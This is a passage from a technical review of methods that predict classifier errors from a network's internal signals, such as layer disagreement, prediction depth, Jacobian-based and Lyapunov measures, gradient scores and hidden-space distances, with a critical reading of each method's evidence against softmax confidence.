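$$\tilde C(x) = \frac{C(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If the mean were 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.6, inputs A and B would score 2.5 and −0.5. Normalising makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't change the ranking.

They tested confusion as an error indicator with the same VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet. Normalised confusion averaged −0.29 for correct predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones, while MSP averaged 0.93 and 0.71. Only 5.5% of the errors (228 of 4,135) had less confusion than the average correct prediction, whereas 24% (980) had a higher MSP than the average correct prediction.

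If each average serves as a cutoff, confusion flags 94.5% of the errors and MSP flags 76%, but this doesn't show that confusion ranks errors better. A fair comparison also needs the share of correct predictions that each cutoff flags by mistake. If that share were 45% for confusion and 20% for MSP, the two scores could have the same AUROC. Such a gap is plausible because MSP values are mostly close to 1, and a few low values pull the average down, leaving most correct predictions above the cutoff.

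### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measure how early the layers settle on the final answer. They use a nearest-neighbour probe, which doesn't require training any internal classifiers. At each chosen layer, they find the 30 training images whose hidden representations are closest to the new image's and take their most common label.

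Let $c_\ell(x)$ be the class from the probe at layer $\ell$, with layer 0 as the raw input, and let $\hat y(x)$ be the network's prediction. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every probe agrees with that prediction:

$$d(x) = \min\{\ell : c_m(x) = \hat y(x) \text{ for all } m \ge \ell\}$$

Suppose the network predicts cat, and the probes at layers 0 to 4 give deer, cat, dog, cat and cat. The prediction depth is 3, because the probe at layer 2 is the last to disagree. The calculation uses the network's own prediction rather than the true label, so it also works on new images.

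Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks for each combination of three architectures and four image datasets, leaving out a different random tenth of the training images each time. Predictions for the left-out images were more likely to be correct when their prediction depth was smaller. Depth in one network also predicted how consistently 24 other networks, trained from different random seeds, agreed on an image. Prediction depth can therefore provide some of the information in an ensemble, although the nearest-neighbour searches also require computation.

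The output may already contain much of this information. On CIFAR-10, a test image's average prediction depth correlated at −0.70 with the logarithm of its output margin, the difference between the two largest logits. Images with late agreement therefore tended to have a small margin and usually a low MSP. The correlation uses averages over 25 networks, so it could be weaker within a single network. Baldock and colleagues report accuracy at each depth, which shows that depth is related to errors but not that it ranks them better than MSP does.

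They also found a form of overthinking, in which early layers tended to place an image in the correct class and later layers moved it to a wrong one. This happened with images that had a small prediction depth when the network trained on them with their true label, but a large one when it had not seen them. Ostriches in CIFAR-10's bird class were typical. Of the 100 most extreme cases, the network classified 25% correctly, while the probe at layer 4 classified 98% correctly. Picking out these images requires their true labels, so the result doesn't mean that layer 4 would classify new images better in general.

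### Tracking an image's neighbours through the layers

Font, Jorro-Aragoneses and Alaíz (2025), in *A Framework for Uncertainty Quantification Based on Nearest Neighbors Across Layers*, use nearest neighbours to predict errors directly. Their method works on an already trained network. It stores the activations of every training image at every layer, then finds the closest training images to a new input at each layer. The labels of these neighbours give two kinds of score:

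- **Decision Change** records whether the most common label changes from one layer to the next.
- **Layer Uncertainty** is the entropy of the neighbours' labels at each layer. It is 0 if all the neighbours have the same label and higher if their labels are mixed.

For example, if the neighbours at three layers are mostly cats, then mostly dogs, then mostly dogs, there is one decision change. If the neighbours at the last layer are 11 dogs and 9 cats, Layer Uncertainty is high at that layer even though the most common label is still dog.

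Both scores have a separate value for each layer. Font and colleagues combined these values with logistic regression, a linear model that learned from examples of correct and wrong predictions how much weight to give each one. They trained it on 80% of the test images and evaluated it on the remaining 20%, or 2,000 images. The classifier was a small convolutional network with an accuracy of 98.4% on MNIST and 60.8% on CIFAR-10. AUPR treats errors as the positive class:

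| Score | MNIST AUROC | MNIST AUPR | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.900 | 0.340 | 0.713 | 0.555 |
| Decision Change | 0.837 | 0.251 | 0.711 | 0.557 |
| Layer Uncertainty | 0.926 | 0.248 | 0.723 | 0.564 |
| Both layer scores | 0.928 | 0.268 | 0.735 | 0.576 |
| Both layer scores and MSP | 0.929 | 0.279 | 0.738 | 0.580 |

Decision Change is the only score here that directly measures disagreement between layers. By itself, it was clearly worse than MSP on MNIST and about equal on CIFAR-10. Layer Uncertainty did better, but it measures ambiguity within each layer, including the last ones. Adding Decision Change to Layer Uncertainty raised AUROC by about one point on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on MNIST.

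The MNIST results are also imprecise because an error rate of 1.6% gives only about 32 errors among 2,000 images. With so few errors, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the 0.03 advantage of the layer scores could easily be due to chance, and MSP had the best AUPR. CIFAR-10 had nearly 800 errors, which reduces the standard error to about 0.01 and makes the improvement there more credible.

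Even on CIFAR-10, the comparison is biased towards the layer scores. Logistic regression with MSP as its only input can rescale MSP but can't improve how it ranks predictions, so the 8,000 labelled predictions didn't help the baseline, whereas they did help to find a better combination of the layer scores. A fairer baseline would learn from all ten output probabilities, as relative uncertainty does. The CIFAR-10 network was also much less accurate than typical networks for that dataset, which often exceed 90% accuracy, and the gain might not carry over to them.

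### TULIP

Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions*, use disagreement to decide how much each layer should count. Their method, TULIP, works in four steps:

1. Train a network jointly with internal classifiers spread evenly over its layers. The last layer of each classifier approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty is designed to grow with distance from the training data.
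2. Compute an uncertainty score from the logits $g_k$ of each internal classifier, where $K$ is the number of classes:
$$u = \frac{K}{K + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{g_k}}$$
3. Take unlabelled images that the network did not train on and count how often the predicted class changes from one internal classifier to the next. Treat images with many changes as uncertain and the others as certain.
4. Use logistic regression to learn which weighting of the layers' scores best separates the two groups. The weighted average is the final uncertainty.

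The score in step 2 is high when all the logits are low. With ten classes and every logit at 0, the score is 0.5. If one logit rises to 5, the score falls to 0.06. If all ten logits fall to −3, the score rises to 0.95, although the softmax probabilities remain equal. So TULIP depends on the overall level of the logits as well as on disagreement, and a new image can receive a high score even if all the layers choose the same class.

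Most of the experiments tested whether TULIP could recognise unfamiliar images. The exception used computed tomography (CT) scans of eleven body organs. Benkert and colleagues trained a network on scans from one viewing plane, then tried to detect errors on a mixture of scans from that plane and another. The table compares AUROC for TULIP and an ordinary network of the same architecture:

| Training plane | Added test plane | Ordinary network | TULIP |
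|---|---|---|---|
| Axial | Coronal | 0.906 | 0.915 |
| Axial | Sagittal | 0.850 | 0.869 |
| Coronal | Axial | 0.884 | 0.894 |
| Coronal | Sagittal | 0.780 | 0.794 |
| Sagittal | Axial | 0.754 | 0.778 |
| Sagittal | Coronal | 0.815 | 0.822 |

TULIP was better in all six cases, by 0.7 to 2.4 points. But joint training changes the predictions, so the two networks made different errors. Accuracy on the axial scans was 95.3% with TULIP and 94.6% without it.

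A score can also do well on the mixed test set just by recognising the unfamiliar plane. Suppose a network misclassifies 5 of 100 scans from the familiar plane and 40 of 100 from the other. A score that only identified the plane would have an AUROC of 0.75 for detecting errors, but it couldn't rank scans within either plane by their risk of error. TULIP is good at recognising unfamiliar images, which may explain some of its advantage.

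### Are early layers just weak classifiers?

The main objection to these measures is that early layers may disagree with the output simply because they are poor at the task. In VGG-16, the first internal classifier was right on 24% of Tiny ImageNet images, including 3% that the full network got wrong, so both were right on about 21%. Since the full network was right on 59%, the first classifier disagreed with nearly two-thirds of the network's correct predictions.

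Language models show the same weakness. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) attached classifiers to the layers of BERT-large, a 24-layer language model, for a task with two possible answers. The first three layers mostly gave the correct answer a probability near 0.5, so they had learned little about the task. At the fourth layer, about 12% of the examples had a probability above 0.7 for the wrong answer. If later layers correct such a mistake, the early wrong answer still adds to the measured disagreement.

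A layer that has learned nothing can push the confusion metric in the wrong direction, raising it more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. Suppose an internal classifier always outputs (0.5, 0.5). Its distance is 0.8 from a confident output of (0.9, 0.1) but only 0.2 from an uncertain output of (0.6, 0.4). Three such layers would add 2.4 to the confusion of the confident prediction and 0.6 to that of the uncertain one.

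A weak classifier can still help predict errors, because an image that is easy enough for an early layer is probably easy for the full network too. Suppose the first internal classifier disagrees with 64% of the network's correct predictions and 90% of its wrong ones. Its disagreement alone would predict errors with an AUROC of 0.63, which is poor but better than chance. Here, disagreement indicates that an image is difficult, but not necessarily that the network contains conflicting evidence about it.

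One way to test the objection is to weight each layer by its accuracy. Let $a_i$ be the accuracy of internal classifier $i$ on held-out images, $a$ the accuracy of the full network, and $K$ the number of classes. A simple choice of weight is

$$w_i = \frac{a_i - 1/K}{a - 1/K}$$

which is 0 for a layer that does no better than guessing and 1 for a layer as accurate as the full network. In the two-class example above, accuracies of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the internal classifiers and 0.9 for the full network give weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. The confusion of input A then falls from 2.0 to 0.3, and that of input B from 0.2 to 0.

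If this weighting improves the ranking of errors, the disagreement from early layers was mostly noise. If it makes the ranking worse, those layers provide useful information despite their low accuracy. Neither result would show whether disagreement adds information beyond the network's output.

TULIP's ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, gives indirect evidence that weighting matters. TULIP separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.946 using learned weights and 0.840 using equal weights. The ordinary network reached 0.927, so weighting all layers equally was worse than ignoring them. Benkert and colleagues also found that relying only on early layers gave poor uncertainty scores. However, these tests concern unfamiliar images, and TULIP learns its weights from disagreement rather than errors, so the results can't show how much each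 layer's disagreement contributes to error prediction.

Other controls would be more informative:

- **A separate small network.** If a small network with the same accuracy as an early layer predicts errors equally well by disagreeing with the full network, the signal comes from having a weaker second opinion. If the early layer does better, its connection to the full network matters.
- **Probes on an untrained network.** Baldock and colleagues included these when they compared training methods. Nearest-neighbour probes can classify some images from random features or raw pixels, so agreement at an early layer need not reflect anything the network has learned.
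- **Comparison with similar predictions.** The disagreement at a layer could be measured against its usual level for correct predictions with the same class and a similar MSP. This would remove the distortion from layers that always give (0.5, 0.5).
- **Combination with MSP.** If adding disagreement to MSP doesn't improve the ranking on new images, the disagreement is redundant, however well it performs alone.

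*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) shows why the last control matters, although it studied distances in the last hidden layer, not disagreement between layers. Measuring an image's distance from its predicted class instead of from the whole training set raised AUROC by 5.6 points when distance was the only score, but by only about 0.2 points on ordinary images when distance was combined with MSP. Disagreement between layers could overlap with MSP in the same way, and the correlation between prediction depth and output margin suggests that it partly does.

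The layer at which a network appears to reach its prediction can also depend on the probe. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* compares nearest-neighbour probes with logistic regression on CIFAR-10. Logistic regression separated all the training images after the first convolution, while the nearest-neighbour probes improved more gradually. Training also affects where the classes separate. When Baldock and colleagues changed the loss function and the optimiser so that training did not encourage large margins, only the layers near the output separated the classes.

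### Errors on which the layers agree

No weighting of the layers helps when every layer favours the same wrong class. Baldock and colleagues found many such images, including birds in flight against a blue sky that the network classified as airplanes. The probes assigned these images to the wrong class from the early layers onwards, just as they assigned easy images to the right one. Prediction depth is therefore low for both groups, and using it to measure uncertainty would give these errors low uncertainty.

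The same problem affects methods that use agreement to save computation. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) describes language classifiers that stop once several consecutive internal classifiers agree or enough of them vote for one class. *BEEM* (2025) analyzes a similar rule and notes that a wrong answer is most likely to trigger an early stop when all the earlier classifiers have made the same mistake.

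## Diverging transformations inside the network

Another group of internal measures uses the network's derivatives, mostly with respect to the input, rather than comparing layers. The idea is that a network is less reliable where it treats similar inputs very differently.

### One linear map for each activation pattern

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as their nonlinear function: $\text{ReLU}(a) = \max(0, a)$. A unit with a positive input is active and passes that input on unchanged. A unit with a negative input is inactive and outputs 0. Let $D_\ell(x)$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit in layer $\ell$ and a 0 for each inactive one. The layer then computes

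$$h_\ell = D_\ell(x)\,(W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell)$$

As long as no unit switches on or off, the matrices $D_\ell$ stay the same and nothing nonlinear remains. For every input $x'$ with the same activation pattern as $x$, the logits of a network with $L$ hidden layers are

$$z(x') = J(x)\,x' + c(x), \qquad J(x) = W_{L+1} D_L W_L \cdots D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1$$

$J(x)$ is the Jacobian, and $c(x)$ is a constant that collects the offsets. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) describes such a network as dividing the input space into regions, each with one map of this form, and identifies each region by a code with a 0 or 1 for every unit. This description holds near almost every input. It fails only on the border between two regions, where a unit's input is exactly 0.

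A change in activation pattern means different things in different layers. In *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020) examined ReLU networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units, trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing. In the first two layers, almost every one of the roughly 1,000 test images in a class had its own activation pattern. In the later layers, nearly all the images in a class shared one pattern. Some units in the early layers therefore switch on or off between almost any two images, while a switch in a late layer often accompanies a change of class, which is also visible in the output.

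### Two senses of divergence

Transformations can diverge in two ways. The network can push nearby inputs apart, to a degree that depends on the size of the Jacobian. It can also have different Jacobians at nearby inputs, because some units switch on or off from one input to the other.

If $\delta$ is a small change to the input, then to first order $z(x+\delta) \approx z(x) + J(x)\,\delta$, so the size of the Jacobian $J(x)$ affects how much $z$ changes. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, use this to argue that the Jacobian governs whether a prediction is stable under small disturbances.

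Novak and colleagues measured expansion by the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the output probabilities, which is the square root of the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries. They measured changes of map by counting how many units switched along a path through the input space. On one path through three MNIST training digits of different classes, both measures were low near the digits and higher in between, where the images were blends of digits.

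They also compared the Jacobian norm with the correctness of individual predictions. The inputs with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified inputs had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

The softmax probably explains much of this. With two classes, the derivative of the first class's probability $p$ is

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla(z_1 - z_2)$$

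The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.9999. A confident error therefore has a tiny Jacobian norm unless the logits change extremely fast. Because of this factor, the norm also contains much of the information already in MSP. Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the logits, which lacks this factor, predicted networks' test performance less well.

### A network with two hidden units

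A very small network shows how the two kinds of divergence relate to the output. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two classes, and each hidden unit feeds one class with a weight of 1:

$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad z_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

The network predicts class 1 if $x_1$ is larger and class 2 if $x_2$ is larger. The output margin in the table is the difference between the two logits.

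| Input | Active unit | Logits | Jacobian | Margin | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.61, 0.59) | 1 | (0.02, 0) | $\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ | 0.02 | 0.505 |
| (0.59, 0.61) | 2 | (0, 0.02) | $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 0.02 | 0.505 |
| (0.90, 0.10) | 1 | (0.80, 0) | $\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ | 0.80 | 0.690 |

The inputs (0.61, 0.59) and (0.59, 0.61) are close together, but the network applies completely different maps to them. Small changes near one input affect only the logit of class 1, while small changes near the other affect only the logit of class 2. The network still preserves the distance between the two inputs, which is 0.028 both before and after the transformation to logits. It expands the distance between (0.61, 0.59) and (0.62, 0.58) from 0.014 to 0.020, even though it applies the same map to both.

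In this network, an input's distance from the line where the units switch and the map changes adds no information about errors beyond the output margin. That distance is $|x_1 - x_2|/\sqrt{2}$, and the margin is $|x_1 - x_2|$. The two scores rank inputs in the same order, so they have the same AUROC for detecting errors, whatever the true labels are.

Another network can make the same predictions while applying the same linear map to every positive input. If $z_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $z_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2)$, both units are active for all positive inputs, and the Jacobian is constant over them. The difference between the logits is still $x_1 - x_2$, so the probabilities are identical to those of the original network.

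Units can also switch on or off where the prediction is not in doubt. Suppose the original network had a third hidden unit, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, that added the same amount to both logits. This unit would never affect the probabilities, but the network would apply different maps to (0.90, 0.09) and (0.90, 0.11), even though both points are far from the decision boundary. In a larger network, changes of map might reveal errors that the margin misses, but showing this would require a direct comparison with the margin.

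### Lyapunov exponents

In the study of chaotic systems, a Lyapunov exponent measures how fast two nearby starting points move apart over time. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, apply the idea to classifiers by treating each layer as a time step. They take the Jacobian up to the last hidden layer, $J_L = D_L W_L \cdots D_1 W_1$, and find its largest singular value $\Lambda_1$, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small change to the input. The maximal finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

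$$\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{L} \ln \Lambda_1\big(J_L(x)\big)$$

If 16 layers stretch a small change by a factor of 5 in total, the exponent is $\ln 5 / 16 \approx 0.10$, or about 10% growth per layer. A negative exponent means changes shrink in every direction. Within one network, the exponent and $\Lambda_1$ rank inputs in the same order.

The exponent measures expansion, so it can stay the same when the map changes. In the two-unit network, $\Lambda_1$ is $\sqrt{2}$ on both sides of the decision boundary, so the exponent is 0.35 on both.

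Storm and colleagues began with points in a plane, divided into two classes by a circular boundary. Their networks used tanh instead of ReLU, so the diagonal entries of $D_\ell$ are the slopes of tanh, and the Jacobian changes smoothly instead of jumping. After training, the largest exponents formed ridges along the boundary. A network has to give very different outputs to neighbouring points on opposite sides of the boundary, and it can do this by stretching the space between them.

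Adding layers sharpened the ridges, although the total stretching on a ridge levelled off once it was enough to separate neighbouring points of different classes. Widening the layers made the ridges fade, because a wide layer places the inputs in a space with so many dimensions that the output layer can separate the classes without much local stretching. In a network with two hidden layers of random weights, training only the output layer gave fewer errors as the hidden layers became wider. An accurate classifier can therefore have no ridge at its decision boundary, so the exponent may be less useful in wide networks.

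Storm and colleagues trained a narrow network, with 16 hidden layers of 20 units, to 98.88% accuracy on MNIST. They found small or negative exponents at the centres of the clusters formed by the ten digits, and larger ones between the clusters. They also changed an image of a 9 in small steps until the network classified it as a 4. The exponent rose as the image approached the boundary and fell on the other side.

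MNIST test images with larger exponents had a higher error rate. They also had higher predictive uncertainty, which Storm and colleagues computed from network outputs as the entropy of an ensemble of ten networks. Storm and colleagues did not report an AUROC or compare the exponent with the network's own MSP, so it is unclear whether the exponent would improve error detection.

Training can also be designed to suppress the ridges. In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) studied networks whose layers form a continuous process instead of separate steps. On two-dimensional data, they found ridges at the class boundaries, then suppressed them by penalising large exponents during training. This made the networks less sensitive to small changes in the input. The exponent near a boundary therefore depends partly on the training method.

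### When the exponent peaks at the boundary

*Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) derives when the largest exponents lie on the decision boundary. The answer depends on whether the Jacobian ends at the probabilities, the logits or a hidden layer. Most of the results assume equally common classes that form round Gaussian clouds of the same width, and a network that has learned the output that minimizes its loss.

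With two classes, the probability of class 1 is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha r})$, where $r$ is the signed distance from the boundary and $\alpha$ is larger for better-separated classes. The Jacobian of the probability has only one nonzero singular value:

$$\Lambda_p = \alpha\,p(1-p)$$

This peaks where $p = 0.5$, so the ridge lies exactly on the boundary. But because $\alpha$ is the same for all inputs, the exponent depends only on $p$ and ranks inputs exactly as MSP does.

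At the logits, the result depends on the loss function. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, gives a logit of $\alpha r$, which has the same slope everywhere. The exponent is therefore constant, so its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5, while MSP still ranks inputs by their distance from the boundary. Training with squared error on targets of −1 and 1 leaves the predictions unchanged but gives a logit of $\tanh(\alpha r/2)$, which is steepest at the boundary and produces a ridge. Storm and colleagues used squared error in their two-dimensional experiments, which may have made ridges more likely.

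With three or more classes, the exponent can rank inputs wrongly even when the probabilities are perfect. Panahi and colleagues consider classes whose centres are all equally far apart. The stretching at the probabilities is then proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the matrix $\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, which again depends only on the output. The table gives this eigenvalue for three sets of probabilities, with very small values rounded to 0:

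| Class probabilities | Largest eigenvalue | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.375 | 25% |
| (0.50, 0.50, 0) | 0.500 | 50% |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.333 | 67% |

MSP ranks all three correctly, but the exponent is lowest for the three-way tie, which is the most likely to be an error. For the same reason, part of a decision boundary can be a valley in the exponent instead of a ridge. Panahi and colleagues proved that, with three classes, this happens where the two leading classes each have a probability below about 0.379. They confirmed it with a small trained network, which had a valley where both probabilities were 0.35 and a ridge where both were 0.40.

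A hidden layer may stretch inputs in directions that don't affect the output. In one example, the hidden units are $\tanh(x_1)$ and $\tanh(2(x_1 - 1))$, and the output uses only the first. The layer stretches inputs by a factor of 1.01 at the decision boundary, $x_1 = 0$, and by a factor of 2.04 at $x_1 = 1$, well away from the boundary.

A trained network showed the same effect on a dataset of two interlocking crescents. For 924 of 4,813 test points, or 19%, the hidden layer stretched inputs more at the point than at the nearest part of the boundary. Panahi and colleagues then trained a copy of the network with penalties on this stretching, which reduced the number to 6. Its accuracy was 96.96%, compared with 96.94% for a copy trained further without the penalties. Hidden exponents can therefore change greatly with almost no change in accuracy.

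The exponent could add information beyond the output only by measuring stretching that does not affect the output. Panahi and colleagues did not test whether errors were more common at the 924 points, so it is unknown whether this stretching helps predict errors or is just noise.

### Distance to the decision boundary

The exponent counts stretching in every direction, but only some directions bring an input closer to another class. A more targeted score estimates how far the input would have to move before the prediction changed. Let $a$ be the predicted class, $b$ another class, and $m_b(x) = z_a(x) - z_b(x)$ the margin between them. For a small change $\delta$,

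$$m_b(x+\delta) \approx m_b(x) + \nabla m_b(x) \cdot \delta$$

The prediction changes when the margin reaches zero. The shortest $\delta$ that achieves this points directly against the gradient:

$$\delta = -\frac{m_b(x)}{\lVert\nabla m_b(x)\rVert^2}\,\nabla m_b(x), \qquad d_b(x) = \lVert\delta\rVert = \frac{m_b(x)}{\lVert \nabla m_b(x)\rVert}$$

The gradient is the difference between two rows of the Jacobian. With more than two classes, the estimated distance to the boundary is the smallest $d_b$, which may not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. Panahi and colleagues use the two-class version to measure robustness.

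The distance and the margin rank inputs differently when the length of the gradient varies enough. Suppose input A has a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 10, while input B has a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 1. A has the larger margin, but its estimated distance is 0.2, compared with 1 for B. The order reverses when the ratio of the gradient lengths is greater than the ratio of the margins, here 10 compared with 2. In the two-unit network, the gradient has length $\sqrt{2}$ everywhere, so the rankings are always the same.

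Dividing the margin by the gradient can change the ranking without improving it. If a network's probabilities are the true class probabilities for each input, MSP already gives the best possible ranking, so the division can only leave it unchanged or make it worse. The resulting distance is more promising where the network is overconfident because its logits change very steeply. Input A could be such a case, since a small disturbance such as camera noise might have moved it across the boundary.

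The formula is also exact only if the map stays the same all the way to the boundary. For example, a network with one input and the margin $m(x) = x + 9\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ has its boundary at $x = 0$. At $x = 1.1$, the margin is 2 and the gradient is 10, so the estimated distance is 0.2 instead of the true 1.1. The estimate is wrong because a unit switches at $x = 1$, which changes the map between the input and the boundary. At $x = 0.9$, the formula gives the correct distance of 0.9. It therefore places the farther input closer to the boundary, while the plain margin ranks the two inputs correctly.

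### Gradients with respect to the weights

An older group of scores uses derivatives with respect to the network's weights instead of its input. In *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018) treat the predicted class $\hat y$ as the true label and compute the gradient of the usual training loss, $-\ln p_{\hat y}$. They interpret a large gradient as uncertainty, because it means that the weights would have to change considerably for the network to fit its own prediction better.

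Much of this gradient comes from the output. For the weights of the last layer, its length is

$$\lVert \nabla_{W_{L+1}} (-\ln p_{\hat y}) \rVert = \lVert p - e_{\hat y}\rVert \; \lVert h_L\rVert$$

where $e_{\hat y}$ has a 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. For the earlier example with probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the output factor $\lVert p - e_{\hat y}\rVert$ is 0.198. The other factor is the length of the last hidden representation. Gradients for earlier layers start from the same difference between $p$ and $e_{\hat y}$, then pass backwards through the intervening layers.

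Oberdiek and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits, and tested each on 200,000 images. They compared gradient scores with MSP and entropy, both for detecting errors and for separating correctly classified digits from unfamiliar images. The table shows the average AUROCs:

| Score | Errors | Handwritten letters | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
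| MSP | 0.978 | 0.876 | 0.930 |
| Entropy | 0.977 | 0.884 | 0.935 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.978 | 0.873 | 0.911 |

The gradient was no better than MSP for detecting errors. Using logistic regression to combine entropy with several gradient scores from every layer did not help either, with AUROCs of at most 0.978, though one combination raised the AUROC for letters to 0.893. The negative result on error detection is useful because all the scores used the same predictions and the test sets were large, but it covers only one easy task.

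*GraN* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) developed the idea further. The method blurs the image slightly and runs the network again, but keeps the class predicted for the original image as the label. If blurring changes the output, the gradient becomes larger. The method sums the absolute values of the gradient in each layer, then uses logistic regression to learn a weight for each layer.

GraN detected ordinary errors with AUROCs of 0.933 on MNIST, 0.893 on CIFAR-10 and 0.919 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Lust and Condurache compared it with a detector based on distances between hidden representations, which scored 0.974, 0.873 and 0.835 respectively. They did not test MSP, so their experiment does not establish whether GraN detects errors better than a measure based on the network's output. MSP had higher AUROCs than GraN on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments,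 but the scores are not directly comparable because those networks made different errors.

### Consistency within a transformer circuit

More recent proposals compare local transformations between parts of a network. In *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency*, Krasnovsky (2025) studies circuits in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A circuit is a group of components that researchers believe performs a particular task, such as recalling a fact. Krasnovsky represents it as a graph, in which an edge from $u$ to $v$ means that component $u$ sends information to component $v$.

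The method borrows the idea of a sheaf, which attaches a vector space to each node of the graph and a linear map to each edge. The vectors are the components' activations $a_u$, and the maps are the local Jacobians $J_{u\to v}$. For each edge, the method multiplies the sender's activation by the Jacobian and compares the result with the receiver's actual activation. The sheaf inconsistency combines the differences over all edges:

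$$C = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{u\to v} \lVert J_{u\to v}\,a_u - a_v\rVert^2}}{\varepsilon + \sqrt{\sum_{u \to v} \big(\lVert a_u\rVert^2 + \lVert a_v\rVert^2\big)}}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose a circuit has one edge, with a Jacobian of 2 and a sender activation of 3, so the receiver's predicted activation is 6. The inconsistency is 0 if the receiver's actual activation is 6, and $3/\sqrt{9+81} \approx 0.32$ if it is 9.

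The numerator of the final score, EICS, measures how well the whole circuit transmits information compared with its separate parts, and the denominator is $1 + C$. Krasnovsky hypothesizes that a low score indicates an unreliable answer.

$C$ can be high when nothing is wrong. If a component adds the activations of two senders, and both are 1, its own activation is 2. Each edge alone predicts 1, so the inconsistency is 0.45 even though the component worked correctly. Components in a transformer usually combine information from many others, so their normal operation would produce a large part of the score.

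Krasnovsky tested the score only on an artificial circuit with six nodes and random weights. As the simulation added noise and made the circuit's two branches less alike, inconsistency rose and EICS fell. Krasnovsky proposes comparing the score with entropy and other baselines on factual questions but has not yet run this experiment, so there is no evidence on whether sheaf inconsistency predicts individual errors.

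### Rotation around a loop

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy*, look for changes in the local transformation along a closed path. In geometry, holonomy is the rotation that a direction undergoes when it is carried around a loop on a curved surface. For a network, the loop consists of slightly altered versions of one image, ending where it began. Their method estimates a rotation of the hidden representation for each step, then multiplies the rotations together. If $H$ is the result, $I$ the identity matrix and $p$ the number of dimensions, the holonomy is

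$$h = \frac{\lVert H - I\rVert_F}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

It is 0 if the rotations cancel out. In two dimensions, it is 0.71 for a total rotation of 90 degrees and 1 for a total rotation of 180 degrees.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis compared 20 networks for CIFAR-10, trained using four methods with five random seeds each. Networks with higher holonomy were usually more accurate on images altered by an attacker, with correlations of about 0.8 for two kinds of attack. After controlling for accuracy on ordinary images, the correlations fell to 0.22 and 0.28, and neither was statistically significant. One training method produced networks with only 12% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 10% for random guessing.

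The average holonomy for each training method was also extremely small, between 3 and 5 parts in ten million. In a separate test on MNIST, a loop of radius zero, which should have a holonomy of exactly 0, gave about 3 parts in ten million, while small loops with a nonzero radius gave slightly less.

A possible reason is that the method, as defined, finds the rotation for each step by aligning a set of hidden representations with itself. The best rotation is then no rotation, so the holonomy should be 0 for any network. If the experiments followed this definition, the reported differences are probably rounding errors.

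Even if their measurements are sound, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis compared only whole networks. They did not test whether loops around misclassified images have higher holonomy than loops around correctly classified ones.

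## Distance and density in the hidden representation

The hidden representation of an input is a point in a space that also contains the representations of the training images. Its position relative to them may indicate how well the training data covers the input. Distance and density measures assume that a prediction is less reliable when few training images lie nearby in this space.

### Class means and Gaussian mixtures

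The Mahalanobis distance summarises each class by its average. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean hidden representation of the training images in class $c$, and let the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describe how widely, and in which directions, images spread around their class means. The distance from a hidden representation $h$ to class $c$ is

$$d_c(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)}$$

The uncertainty score is the distance to the nearest class mean. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to deviations in directions where training images vary a lot.

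A Gaussian mixture estimates how densely training images fill the space around $h$. It gives each class a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution and adds them up, with $\pi_c$ as the share of training images in class $c$:

$$q(h) = \sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(h;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$$

The density score is $-\ln q(h)$, where $q(h)$ is the estimated density of training images at the hidden representation $h$, so the score is high where training images are rare. If the classes are equally common, have the same covariance and lie far apart, the score is close to $\tfrac12 \min_c d_c^2$ plus a constant, where $d_c$ is the Mahalanobis distance to class $c$. Density and Mahalanobis distance then rank inputs in almost the same order.

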